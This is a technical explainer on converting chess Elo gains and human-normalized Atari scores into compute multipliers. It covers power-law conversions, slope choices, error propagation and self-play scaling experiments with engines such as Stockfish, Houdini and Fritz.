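# Converting Elo ratings and normalized game scores into compute multipliers

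## Elo ratings, normalized scores and what a compute multiplier measures

A compute multiplier measures a program's improvement by how much more computing power an older program would need to match it. Suppose a new chess program is rated 100 Elo points above an old one. If the old program would need a computer three times as fast to play as well as the new one, the new program has a compute multiplier of 3. The same method works for programs that play Go or Atari video games, and for language models, as long as someone can measure both how well the program does and how much computing it used.

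To put this exactly, let $P_{\text{old}}(C)$ and $P_{\text{new}}(C)$ be the performance that the old and new methods reach with an amount of compute $C$. The compute multiplier at $C$ is

$$M = \frac{C'}{C}, \quad \text{where} \quad P_{\text{old}}(C') = P_{\text{new}}(C).$$

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use this definition for language models in *LeRoPE*. They measure performance by the loss, which is a model's prediction error on text held back from training. They changed how a model encodes the positions of words, and found that the standard encoding needed 3.4% more training compute to match the loss of their largest model, a multiplier of 1.034. For their smallest model the multiplier was about 1.07, so it varies with $C$ even for one small change to one kind of model. The variation can be much larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its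 estimated efficiency gains in language models, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefit depends on the amount of compute.

Chess has the same complication. The forum post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets extra compute until it catches up. In the post's made-up example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's compute in the first match (a multiplier of 100), and the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute in the second. Both multipliers would be correct. Programmers design new engines for fast machines, so the second multiplier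 includes the gain from that adaptation as well as from better software in general.

Names for the multiplier and closely related quantities include "efficiency factor", "effective compute" and "compute-equivalent gain". *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to estimate compute-equivalent gain by finding a small model with an enhancement that outperforms a larger model without it, then comparing their training budgets. The ratio of the budgets is a lower bound on the gain, since an even larger model without the enhancement might also have lost. A chess match also gives a lower bound if the new engine wins while running on a slower computer than the old one.

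### Elo ratings

The Elo system takes its name from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor who devised it for human chess players. The World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. A rating exists to predict results. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, and a player whose rating is $D$ points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

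For equal players, $D$ is 0 and $E$ is one half. For a lead of 100 points, $10^{-D/400}$ is about 0.56, so $E$ is 1/1.56, or 64%. For a lead of 400 points, $10^{-D/400}$ is 0.1, so $E$ is 1/1.1, or 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1.

The new chess program should therefore score about 64 points in 100 games against the old one. It could do so with 64 wins and 36 losses, or with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The formula has no separate term for draws, so both results give the same rating difference.

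Elo ratings are based on the Bradley-Terry model, which Neumann and Gros (2022) describe in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. Each player $i$ has a playing strength $\gamma_i$, and the player's expected score against player $j$ is $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. The player's Elo rating is $r_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$, so a gain of 100 points at any rating multiplies strength by $10^{0.25}$, or about 1.78.

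The figure 1.78 is a ratio of strengths. It equals the ratio of compute, and so answers the opening question, only if strength grows in direct proportion to compute. The rating formula does not include compute, so that relationship has to be measured for each program.

Converting an Elo gain into a compute multiplier requires the Elo per doubling, the points a program gains when its compute doubles. A commenter under the chess-engine post, who was running benchmarks of this kind, put it at about 300 points when an engine has very little compute, about 30 points some ten doublings later, and about 70 in the range where engines usually operate. A 100-point gain would then be worth about a quarter more compute in the first case, about ten times as much in the second, and about 2.7 times as much in the third. These are one person's working estimates, but they show that the same Elo gain can correspond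 to very different compute multipliers.

Elo ratings are also relative. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A 2300 rating on a Go server can't be compared with a 2300 rating in a chess federation, and even two chess organizations can give the same person different ratings. A program's rating also depends on the choice of opponents. Another commenter on the same post pointed to a public rating series for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, that comes from matches between its own versions, and said that such matches overstate the gain. If so, a multiplier calculated from the series would be too large.

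### Human-normalized scores

In most Atari games, a program (researchers usually call it an agent) collects points instead of winning or losing against an opponent, and scores from different games aren't comparable. For example, the professional tester whose results serve as the human reference averaged 30.5 points in *Breakout* and 69,571 in *Private Eye*.

Games with the largest scores would dominate an average of raw scores, so researchers rescale the scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for this research, considers dividing by the score of an agent that presses buttons at random. This works badly because the random agent scores close to 0 in *Freeway*, so agents with 10 to 20 points get normalized scores in the thousands, while no learning agent got above 1 in *Asteroids*. The paper also suggests human reference scores, but warns that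 they have their own problems.

Human scores won anyway. DeepMind's 2015 work on DQN, a neural network that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image, fixed two points for each game. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe them: random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%. The human-normalized score is

$$\text{score}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

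A negative value means that the agent did worse than random play. A value above 100% means that it beat the tester, and nothing in the formula prevents this, because the tester's average is a reference and not a maximum. The scores that *Agent57* (2020) lists for MuZero, a later DeepMind agent, show how far above 100% an agent can go:

| Game | Random | Human | MuZero | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
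| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 260.1 | 172% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100 | 833% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 2,994% |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 741,812.6 | 10,748% |

The percentages depend heavily on the gap between the tester's score and the random agent's, and on how many points the game allows, so they don't show that MuZero is sixty times better at *Alien* than at *Bowling*. In *Boxing* the gap is 12 points, so each extra point adds more than 8 percentage points, up to the limit of 100 points, which MuZero and both other agents in the comparison reach. In *Alien*, an extra point adds about a hundredth of a percentage point.

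*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its random and human scores from the 2015 work, so a normalized score from this year is on the same scale as one from a decade ago. However, the human scores came from professional testers, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the label "Expert" for scores normalized this way. An untrained person would set a lower reference score.

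Unlike an Elo difference, a normalized score does not predict anything. Two final scores are also not enough to calculate a compute multiplier. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) changed the step of DQN's learning rule that made it overestimate the value of its own moves, and kept the network and settings the same. The normalized score rose from 54% to 111% in *Zaxxon*, from 233% to 617% in *Road Runner* and from 17% to 397% in *Double Dunk*. These are gains in performance at roughly fixed compute, whereas a compute multiplier compares the compute needed to reach the same performance. To calculate one, we would need to know how DQN's score in each game would have changed with more training. The final scores do not show whether DQN would have reached 111% in *Zaxxon* with twice the training or would never have reached it.

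### Search compute, training compute and game experience

The word "compute" in these comparisons can refer to different kinds of work, and a multiplier for one kind says little about another.

A traditional chess engine does nearly all its computing during the game, when it looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it finds. The usual measure of this search compute is the number of positions, or nodes, that the engine examines per move. A faster processor and a longer thinking time both raise it. Participants in the discussion under the chess-engine post proposed charting each engine's Elo against nodes per turn. They added that memory might have a separate effect, and that any other measure would do as long as it was proportional to the compute actually used.

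A program with a neural network has usually done most of its computing before its first game. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to produce the network. A comment on the same post gives the example of KataGo, an open-source Go program that reaches a rating of about 2300 on a public Go server with one processor core and a single simulated line of play per move. The commenter says that older Go programs cannot reach this level even on large computing clusters. If one counts only search compute, KataGo's multiplier over those programs has no finite value, since no $C'$ satisfies the definition. Counting training compute as well makes KataGo's side of the ratio far larger, but the older programs still never reach its rating.

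Training and search also overlap. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns from games against itself, and it searches before every move of those games. Neumann and Gros, who trained small AlphaZero-style agents, therefore calculate training compute as

$$C = S \cdot T \cdot F \cdot D.$$

Here $S$ is the number of times the training process updates the network, $T$ the number of simulations per move, $F$ the cost of running the network once, and $D$ the number of new positions required before each update. The formula omits the cost of the updates themselves, because the agents run the network forwards about 2,000 times for every backward pass that adjusts it. Almost all of such an agent's training compute is therefore spent on search in practice games. Extra simulations add to training compute only when they are run in those games, since simulations in a tournament count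 as search compute.

Game experience is a third quantity, and it is easy to confuse with compute. Atari researchers often report how many frames of a game an agent saw while learning, and the performance an agent reaches per unit of experience is its sample efficiency. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) the "200x" counts experience. The paper's agent, MEME, averaged about 862,000 points in *Asterix* after 200 million frames, against about 763,000 for the older Agent57 after 90 billion. That is at least a 450-fold saving in frames. The saving in compute could be quite different, because an agent can have a larger network or learn more from each frame, and both cost FLOP. (For scale, the 2015 DQN setup took about a week on one graphics processor to get through 200 million frames.)

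*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares the image recognition network GoogLeNet with AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's accuracy after 11 times fewer passes through the training images, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much computing, so training compute fell by a factor of 4.3.

### Why convert scores into compute

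The main reason for converting scores into compute, given by Hernandez and Brown, is that gains in accuracy, Elo, game points or loss are hard to interpret, even within a single metric. A rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, although both are 5 points. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance gives a single unit for progress on all these metrics. The training compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, and AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go with an eighth of the training compute. Hernandez and Brown treat the Go figure as a different sort of evidence because it covers one year and mostly the work of one research group.

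Compute multipliers are now common outside games. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that better algorithms doubled effective compute in that field about every nine months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea to general-purpose models, and notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released the month before, with around a fifth of the training compute. A gain in chess or Atari can be compared with these results if there is a sound way to convert it into a compute multiplier.

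Games are attractive for this because their records are long. To study how much software improves when people put more research into it, the chess-engine post uses chess because of its unusually long history and its clear, consistent measure of performance. One commenter objected that this choice is biased because a field has a long, smooth record only if nobody solved its problem quickly, and chess programs advanced for decades by accumulating small, chess-specific tricks. This seems to be a valid objection to generalizing from chess to AI as a whole, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of converting a chess rating into compute.

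A more direct worry for the conversion is that a small change in the performance target can change the multiplier a lot. In a footnote, Hernandez and Brown report that the AlexNet they trained took 90 passes through the data to reach 79.1% accuracy but was already at 78.8% after 62. If they had stopped training there, they would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. AlexNet's learning curve was nearly flat by then, so lowering the target by 0.3 percentage points would have cut the multiplier by almost a third.

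## How a rating gain is turned into a compute multiplier

The simplest assumption about how the old program's playing strength grows with its compute is a power law, in which strength is proportional to $C^a$ for some constant exponent $a$. Since an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, the old program's rating is then

$$r = 400\,a \log_{10} C + \text{constant}.$$

Ten times the compute adds $400a$ points. Doubling the compute adds $400a \log_{10} 2$, or about $120a$ points, and this is the Elo per doubling, $s$. To gain $D$ points, the program needs $D/s$ doublings, so the compute multiplier is

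$$M = 10^{D/(400a)} = 2^{D/s}.$$

A gain of 100 points corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.78 if $a$ is 1, or 3.16 if $a$ is 0.5 (strength grows as the square root of compute).

The power law also predicts the result of a match between two copies of a program that differ only in compute. As Neumann and Gros show, copy $i$ has an expected score against copy $j$ of

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^a}.$$

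With $a = 1$, a copy with twice the compute should score two-thirds of the points. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives this as a rule of thumb for the board game Hex. However, the paper's measured slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute implies an exponent of $a = 1.25$ and a score closer to 70%.

Chess programmers have used the conversion for more than twenty years, mostly to predict the rating gain from a speedup. Byrne (2003), in *How many ELO-points can i expect for getting an Engine 20% faster*, quotes a formula from another forum member, Ricardo Gibert. The expected gain is the logarithm of the speedup divided by the logarithm of 2, multiplied by the Elo gain per doubling of speed. With Gibert's rule of thumb of 50 points per doubling, an engine that runs 20% faster should gain about 13 points.

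*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures software progress in the chess engine Stockfish by converting a rating gap of $D$ Elo points into a compute-efficiency factor of $e^{D/142.987}$, which equals $2^{D/s}$ with $s$ at about 99 points. The paper finds that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. Gibert's 50 points per doubling would have given about twice as many doublings from the same ratings.

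### Changing the scale of the score

The logarithm in the Elo formula might seem to affect the multiplier, but it has no effect if the multiplier comes from matching performance. Suppose we replace every score $P$ with $g(P)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always becomes a higher number. Then

$$g(P_{\text{old}}(C')) = g(P_{\text{new}}(C)) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P_{\text{old}}(C') = P_{\text{new}}(C).$$

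The same $C'$ solves both equations, so the multiplier $M = C'/C$ is the same whether we measure the two programs by Elo, by playing strength or by expected score against one fixed opponent.

A compute multiplier depends only on when two performances are equal, so the choice of performance scale doesn't affect it. Most other comparisons do depend on the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) points out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of the gaps to mean anything. The paper asks whether cheap models will eventually catch up with expensive ones, and the answer differs between scales. In a game without draws, playing strength can rise without limit, while the win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. A gap between two programs can therefore persist in playing strength but vanish in win rate.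 The paper's example is chess against humans, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, however much stronger the best engines become.

In practice, some scales are still easier to use than others. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, a program's expected score is 99.0%, and gaining another 100 points raises it only to 99.4%. A tester would need thousands of games to see the difference. The argument applies only to a single score. If we average scores from several Atari games, rescaling one game's score changes its weight in the average, which can change the amount of compute at which two agents match.

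Diminishing returns therefore don't prevent us from finding a compute multiplier by themselves. Suppose that the old program gains 80 points from one doubling of compute and 20 from the next. We can still find the right $C'$ by matching the two programs, because we only need to check whether the old program plays as well as the new one with that much compute. The curve can even have an irregular shape. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a shooting game, *StarPilot*, in which an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points but not much more to average 15 or 20. They replace each score with the minimum training compute needed to reach it, which is another increasing rescaling. They can't use it to extrapolate to scores that none of their agents reached, and we likewise can't find a multiplier for a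 rating that the old program never reached unless we assume a formula for the curve.

### Slopes borrowed from somewhere else

Most problems arise when people skip the match and instead calculate the multiplier as $2^{D/s}$, using a value of $s$ measured under other conditions.

The slope may have been measured at the wrong level of compute. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, halving Stockfish's thinking time lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points, compared with the usual figure of 70 per doubling. At 14 points per doubling, a 100-point gain converts to a compute multiplier of 141 instead of 2.7.

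The constant in *Estimating Idea Production* is a less extreme case. The paper cites the Stockfish project's published figures for the Elo gained from speedups. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a blog post that reproduces such figures, gives 1.43 Elo for each 1% of extra speed at the longer of two time limits. This works out at just under 100 Elo per doubling of speed, so the constant almost certainly comes from this figure. The largest speedup in the underlying tests was apparently 16%, about a fifth of a doubling. Growth of 55% a year soon adds up to several doublings, so the paper assumes that the Elo gain per doubling stays the same far outside the tested range.

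For faster games, the blog post gives 2.10 Elo for each 1% of speed, or about 146 points per doubling. The difference matters because rating gaps also vary with the time limit. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18 is 190 points above Stockfish 13 in its short games but only 93 points above it in its long games. Converting both gaps at 99 points per doubling gives multipliers of 3.8 and 1.9. If we use 146 for the short games, the first multiplier falls to 2.5 and most of the disagreement disappears. This check is rough because the index and the Stockfish project may have used different time limits.

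Another problem with a slope fitted across many different programs is that it may include gains from better software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and associates each tenfold increase in computing power with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. But the later programs also had better software. If some of those points came from the software, 73 is too high for any single program, and multipliers calculated from it will be too low.

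The rating gap and the slope should also come from the same pool of players. Suppose that matches between versions of one engine exaggerate all rating differences by 30%, and that a new version's true gain is 100 points and the true slope is 50 points per doubling of compute. The correct multiplier is $2^{100/50}$, or 4. If both numbers come from the exaggerated pool, they are 130 and 65, and the multiplier is still 4. If only the gain comes from that pool, the multiplier is $2^{130/50}$, or about 6.1.

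The conversion fails differently when the old program's curve has a flat stretch. Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four agents' ratings stopped rising as play approached perfection. On such a plateau, a program with a hundred times the compute has the same rating as one with ten times the compute, so many values of $C'$ satisfy the definition. We could take the smallest, but small measurement errors would change it a lot. If the old program levels off below the new program's rating, as the older Go programs did below KataGo's, the multiplier is undefined. A strictly increasing rescaling can't remove a plateau, because equal scores stay equal. A score cap also creates a plateau, because it gives the same value to scores that used to differ.

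### Adding up local slopes

When the old program's Elo per doubling changes with its rating, we can split the rating gap into pieces, divide each piece by the slope that applies there, and add up the doublings. If $s(r)$ is the old program's Elo per doubling when its rating is $r$, then

$$\log_2 M = \int_{r_{\text{old}}}^{r_{\text{new}}} \frac{dr}{s(r)}.$$

Suppose an old program has a rating of 3000 on an ordinary computer. It gains 60 points per doubling of compute until it reaches 3120, and 20 points per doubling after that. A new program has a rating of 3180 on the same computer. To catch up, the old program needs two doublings for the first 120 points and three more for the last 60, so the multiplier is $2^5$, or 32. Assuming 60 points per doubling for the whole gap would give three doublings and a multiplier of 8, while assuming 20 would give nine doublings and a multiplier of 512.

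Language-model researchers do something similar with loss. Karypis et al. and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) both train the baseline method at several compute budgets and join the results with straight lines. Outside the measured range, they extend the nearest line.

The budgets have to be close together. Karypis and colleagues warn that drawing a straight line across a tenfold or larger gap overestimates the multiplier. If we had tested the invented chess program only on the ordinary computer and on one 32 times as fast, a straight line between the two results would have given 36 points per doubling throughout. We would have thought the program needed ten times the compute to reach 3120, when it needs only four times. Extending the last line beyond the measured range underestimates the multiplier if returns keep diminishing, because the old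 program will gain less from each further doubling than the line predicts, so it will need more compute.

### Why the multiplier depends on the performance level

The integral uses only the old program's slopes because it measures how much compute the old program needs to reach the new one's rating. Another method is to reduce the new program's compute until its rating falls to the old one's. This uses the new program's slopes, so it can give a different multiplier.

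Suppose that the new program in the example loses 60 points each time we halve its compute. With an ordinary computer counted as 1, the two programs need the following amounts of compute:

| Rating | Compute for old program | Compute for new program | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 1 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 3060 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 3120 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 3140 | 8 | 0.63 | 13 |
| 3160 | 16 | 0.79 | 20 |
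| 3180 | 32 | 1 | 32 |

On a chart of rating against the logarithm of compute, the multiplier corresponds to the horizontal distance between the two curves. Up to 3120 the curves are parallel, and the multiplier is 8 at every rating. Above 3120 the old program's curve becomes flatter, so the multiplier grows. A multiplier therefore needs to be reported with the rating at which it applies.

Where both slopes are constant, each doubling of the new program's compute multiplies $M$ by

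$$2^{\,s_{\text{new}}/s_{\text{old}} - 1}.$$

In the top part of the table, the slopes are 60 and 20, so doubling the new program's compute from 0.5 to 1 multiplies $M$ by 4. When the slopes are equal, the multiplier stays the same. If the new program had the flatter curve, the multiplier would shrink as compute increased, and the old program could eventually become more efficient.

The multiplier can also depend on scale in language models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard network with one that gains extra layers during training, and fits a curve of loss against compute for each. The multiplier is 1.55 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 1.8 at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, and the paper projects 2.7 at $10^{25}$.

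*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds a larger effect when it compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. With the irreducible loss subtracted, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

The rate of progress can therefore also depend on which old method we choose for comparison. In the paper's hypothetical example, a series of ever larger Transformers all have one extra improvement that halves the compute they need. Their multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the two curves move apart as compute increases, but it stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers, which means no progress. A chess engine's multiplier could behave the same way if its Elo gain per doubling of compute differs from the older reference engine's.

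### How rating errors become compute errors

Since the rating gap is in the exponent, an error of $e$ points in the gap multiplies or divides the compute multiplier by $2^{e/s}$. A 10-point error, which is small for a chess rating, changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.10 at 70 Elo per doubling and 1.64 at 14 Elo per doubling.

Errors in the slope can be worse. If the true slope is half the one we used, the true multiplier is the square of our answer, so a factor of 2 should have been 4, and a factor of 10 should have been 100. The table shows how much a 100-point gain is worth at each of the chess slopes mentioned above:

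| Elo per doubling | Origin of the slope | Multiplier for 100 points | Factor for a 10-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | Stockfish, small speedups in faster games | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 99 | Stockfish, small speedups in slower games | 2.0 | 1.07 |
| 73 | Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 | 2.6 | 1.10 |
| 70 | Usual figure for chess engines | 2.7 | 1.10 |
| 50 | Gibert's rule of thumb from 2003 | 4.0 | 1.15 |
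| 14 | Stockfish with half the thinking time | 141 | 1.64 |

Excluding the last row, the slopes differ by a factor of about three and the multipliers by a factor of 2.5. For a 300-point gain, the multipliers would differ by a factor of 16, from 4 in the top row to 64 at 50 points per doubling.

The 14-point slope comes from a match of only 100 games. Between nearly equal players, the standard error of such a match is about 35 Elo points if there are no draws, and about 15 if four-fifths of the games are draws. The true slope could easily be 30 points per doubling, and a 100-point gain would then correspond to a 10-fold increase in compute instead of a 141-fold increase.

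## Chess experiments that reduce an engine's computing power

The 14-point slope comes from the first match in a longer series. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, from July 2021, Hippke had Stockfish 8 (2016) play a copy of itself with half the thinking time. That copy then played one with a quarter of the original time, and so on through twelve halvings. The strongest copy examined about 17.5 million positions (nodes) per move and the weakest about 4,300. The program stayed the same throughout, so the whole drop in rating comes from the reduced compute.

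Self-play gives only rating differences, so Hippke needed one rating from elsewhere to fix the scale. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 on CCRL, a public rating list for chess engines, when playing 40 moves in 15 minutes (22.5 seconds per move) on an Athlon 64 processor. Hippke estimated from benchmarks that the engine examines 777,000 nodes per second on that processor, or 17.5 million per move. He assumed his own computer was ten times as fast, so it needed 2.24 seconds for the same work. The strongest copy therefore got 90 seconds for 40 moves, and its first opponent got 45.

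| Thousand nodes per move | Rating | Elo lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

The first four halvings of compute lowered the rating by 97 points in total, so a 100-point gain near the top of the ladder corresponds to about 16 times the compute. The last halving alone lowered it by 335 points, so the same gain at the bottom corresponds to $2^{100/335}$, or about 1.2 times the compute. Using the average over the whole ladder, 117 points per halving, would give a multiplier of 1.8 for any 100-point gain, which is far too low at the top and too high at the bottom.

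### How reliable the ladder is

The first match had only 100 games, too few to distinguish its 14-point loss from zero. Hippke raised the number to 1,000 only for the second half of the ladder, so the next few losses are probably just as uncertain. If 70% of the games were draws, each of the first four losses has a standard error of about 19 points, and their average of 24 has a 95% interval from about 6 to 43. A 100-point gain could then correspond to anywhere from 5 times the compute to more than 100,000 times. We can be fairly sure the curve is flatter at the top than at the bottom, but the factor of 16 is a rough guess.

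In the second half, by contrast, the losses vary too much for sampling error to explain. They go from 175 points to 86 and then to 277, while a match of 1,000 games has a standard error of at most about 17 points here. Small software delays are one possible cause. If Hippke kept using time limits all the way down, the weakest copy had about 0.02 seconds for 40 moves, so such delays would matter a lot.

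In the first version of the experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke kept memory constant while he cut the number of nodes, and noted that this may be unrealistic for very old machines. Computers from the early 1990s had much less memory, so Stockfish 8 would probably have played worse on one than it did in the experiment with the same number of nodes.

Hippke also converted node counts into calendar years to estimate when an ordinary computer could first have run Stockfish 8 at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The 2020 version used general ratings of processor speed and gave 1994. The 2021 version used benchmarks of Stockfish itself on old processors and gave 1997. Hippke warns that most of these conversions could be off by a factor of a few, which would affect the dates but not the Elo per doubling.

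The 2020 version is a useful check because Stockfish 8 played a series of older engines as well as itself. Its rating fell from about 3400 to 2850 as processor speed fell from 100,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to 68 MIPS. It therefore lost an average of 52 points per halving of speed, compared with 58 for the drop from 3302 to 2850 in the 2021 ladder. These averages agree well, but the 2020 description is too coarse to confirm where the flattening begins.

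### The same experiment with other engines

Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, ran a cleaner version with Houdini 3, an engine from about 2013. He fixed the number of nodes per move instead of the time and played many more games. Each of the first six matches had 5,000 games, each of the next three had about 2,000, and each of the last four had about 1,000. Starting from 2,000 nodes per move, successive doublings gained 303, 280, 237, 208, 179, 156, 136, 134, 115, 93, 79, 78 and 68 Elo points. The curve fitted to the first twelve gains predicts about 71 points for the thirteenth, which Laskos then measured as 68.

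Averaging three doublings at a time smooths out some of the irregularity in the Stockfish 8 data and lets us compare the two engines:

| Nodes per move | Stockfish 8, Elo per doubling | Multiplier for 100 points | Houdini 3, Elo per doubling | Multiplier for 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 32,000 | 271 | 1.3 | 242 | 1.3 |
| 32,000 to 256,000 | 105 | 1.9 | 157 | 1.6 |
| 256,000 to 2 million | 70 | 2.7 | 114 | 1.8 |
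| 2 million to 16 million | 21 | 29 | 75 | 2.5 |

The engines' figures are similar at the bottom of the range but differ by a factor of more than ten at the top. The Stockfish 8 figures have large errors, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

A test of Stockfish 9, the next version, suggests that the top of Hippke's ladder is too flat. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a collection of articles on a computer-chess website, the engine played a copy of itself that had twice the time. Doubling the time for 40 moves gained 109 points from a start of 15 seconds and 66 points from two minutes. Doublings from 5, 10 and 20 minutes gained 46, 52 and 45 points. The 20-minute match gave the slower copy 30 seconds per move, which even on the old Athlon would have meant more nodes than the top of the Stockfish 8 ladder. The last three matches total only 400 games, so their average gain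 of 47 points has a standard error of about 10. At 47 points per doubling, a 100-point gain is worth 4.4 times the compute rather than 16 times.

The same tests suggest that adding up the gaps between neighbouring time controls overstates the total gap. Going from 15 to 30 seconds gained 109 points and going from 30 to 60 gained 94, a total of 203, but a direct match between 15 and 60 seconds gave only 189. Over three doublings, the sum is 286 and the direct result is 253. Uri Blass, a participant in Laskos's thread, had predicted a discrepancy in this direction, while Laskos expected the direct gap to be slightly larger than the sum if it differed at all. The differences are only one to two standard errors, so the tests don't settle who is right. If Blass is right, a ladder built from matches between neighbours gives ratings that are too low for the players far down it.

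A third series, in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* (2016), apparently used the engine Komodo. Eight doublings, starting from 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move, added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo points. This pattern is close to Houdini's and again much less flat than the one in Hippke's top rungs.

Engines with large neural networks also show diminishing returns, but their nodes aren't comparable with Stockfish 8's because each one requires running the network. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported that one of its networks gained only 1 to 7 Elo points per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. Telling 7 points from zero takes about 2,000 games, even if four-fifths are draws. Hippke's 2020 experiment ran Leela with far less compute,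 on slow processors without a graphics card. Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, which Stockfish 8 matched with about half the compute.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives a more recent example. Its program is rated 1,658 when the network chooses moves without any search, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. A smaller network trained to imitate the first gained 176 points from the same increase, or about 53 per doubling. The program examined four positions at a time with 10,000 searches and sixteen at a time with 100,000. Examining more positions at once makes better use of a graphics processor but can make each search less informative, so the gain per doubling might have been higher if the search procedure had been the same at both levels.

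### Search depth from Belle to Fritz

Ken Thompson began experiments of this kind in the early 1980s with his chess machine Belle, then the world computer champion. In 1982 he played versions of Belle that searched 3 to 8 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) against versions that searched one ply deeper. The extra ply was worth 246 rating points on average, with no sign of diminishing returns. He and Joe Condon ran a second experiment at 4 to 9 plies, which gave 217 points per ply and a slight hint of diminishing returns from the sixth ply onwards. If each extra ply requires searching about 5.5 times as many positions, or roughly two and a half doublings, Belle gained between 88 and 100 points per doubling.

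Several other programs gave similar results, again without clear flattening. The Turk gained about 200 points per ply, and Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of speed. Heinz (2000) reviewed these experiments in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* and concluded that none had enough games to measure the differences reliably. Thompson, for example, played 20 games per match. When the stronger side scores 80%, which corresponds to 241 Elo points, the standard error of a 20-game match without draws is almost 100 points, so a fall from 250 points per ply to 150 could easily go unnoticed.

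Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games and played 14,650 in total with the commercial program Fritz 6. Going from 5 plies to 6 added 159 Elo points, and the next six plies added 169, 137, 118, 112, 101 and 84. He concluded with 95% confidence that the gains were smaller at greater depths. Haworth, in *Self-Play*, recalculated the statistics and found the evidence stronger than Heinz had thought, but there were not enough data to determine how quickly the gains shrink. The deeper version lost around 11% of its games at every depth, while its wins fell from 56% to 36% and draws increased.

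Converting Heinz's figures into compute multipliers requires knowing how many nodes each ply added to the search. Modern engines skip most moves and extend promising lines, so a ply isn't a fixed amount of work. In rebel13.nl's tests, a second ply added 23 points for Stockfish 9 and 429 for ProDeo, an older engine. Stockfish's largest gain, 254 points, came from the ninth ply.

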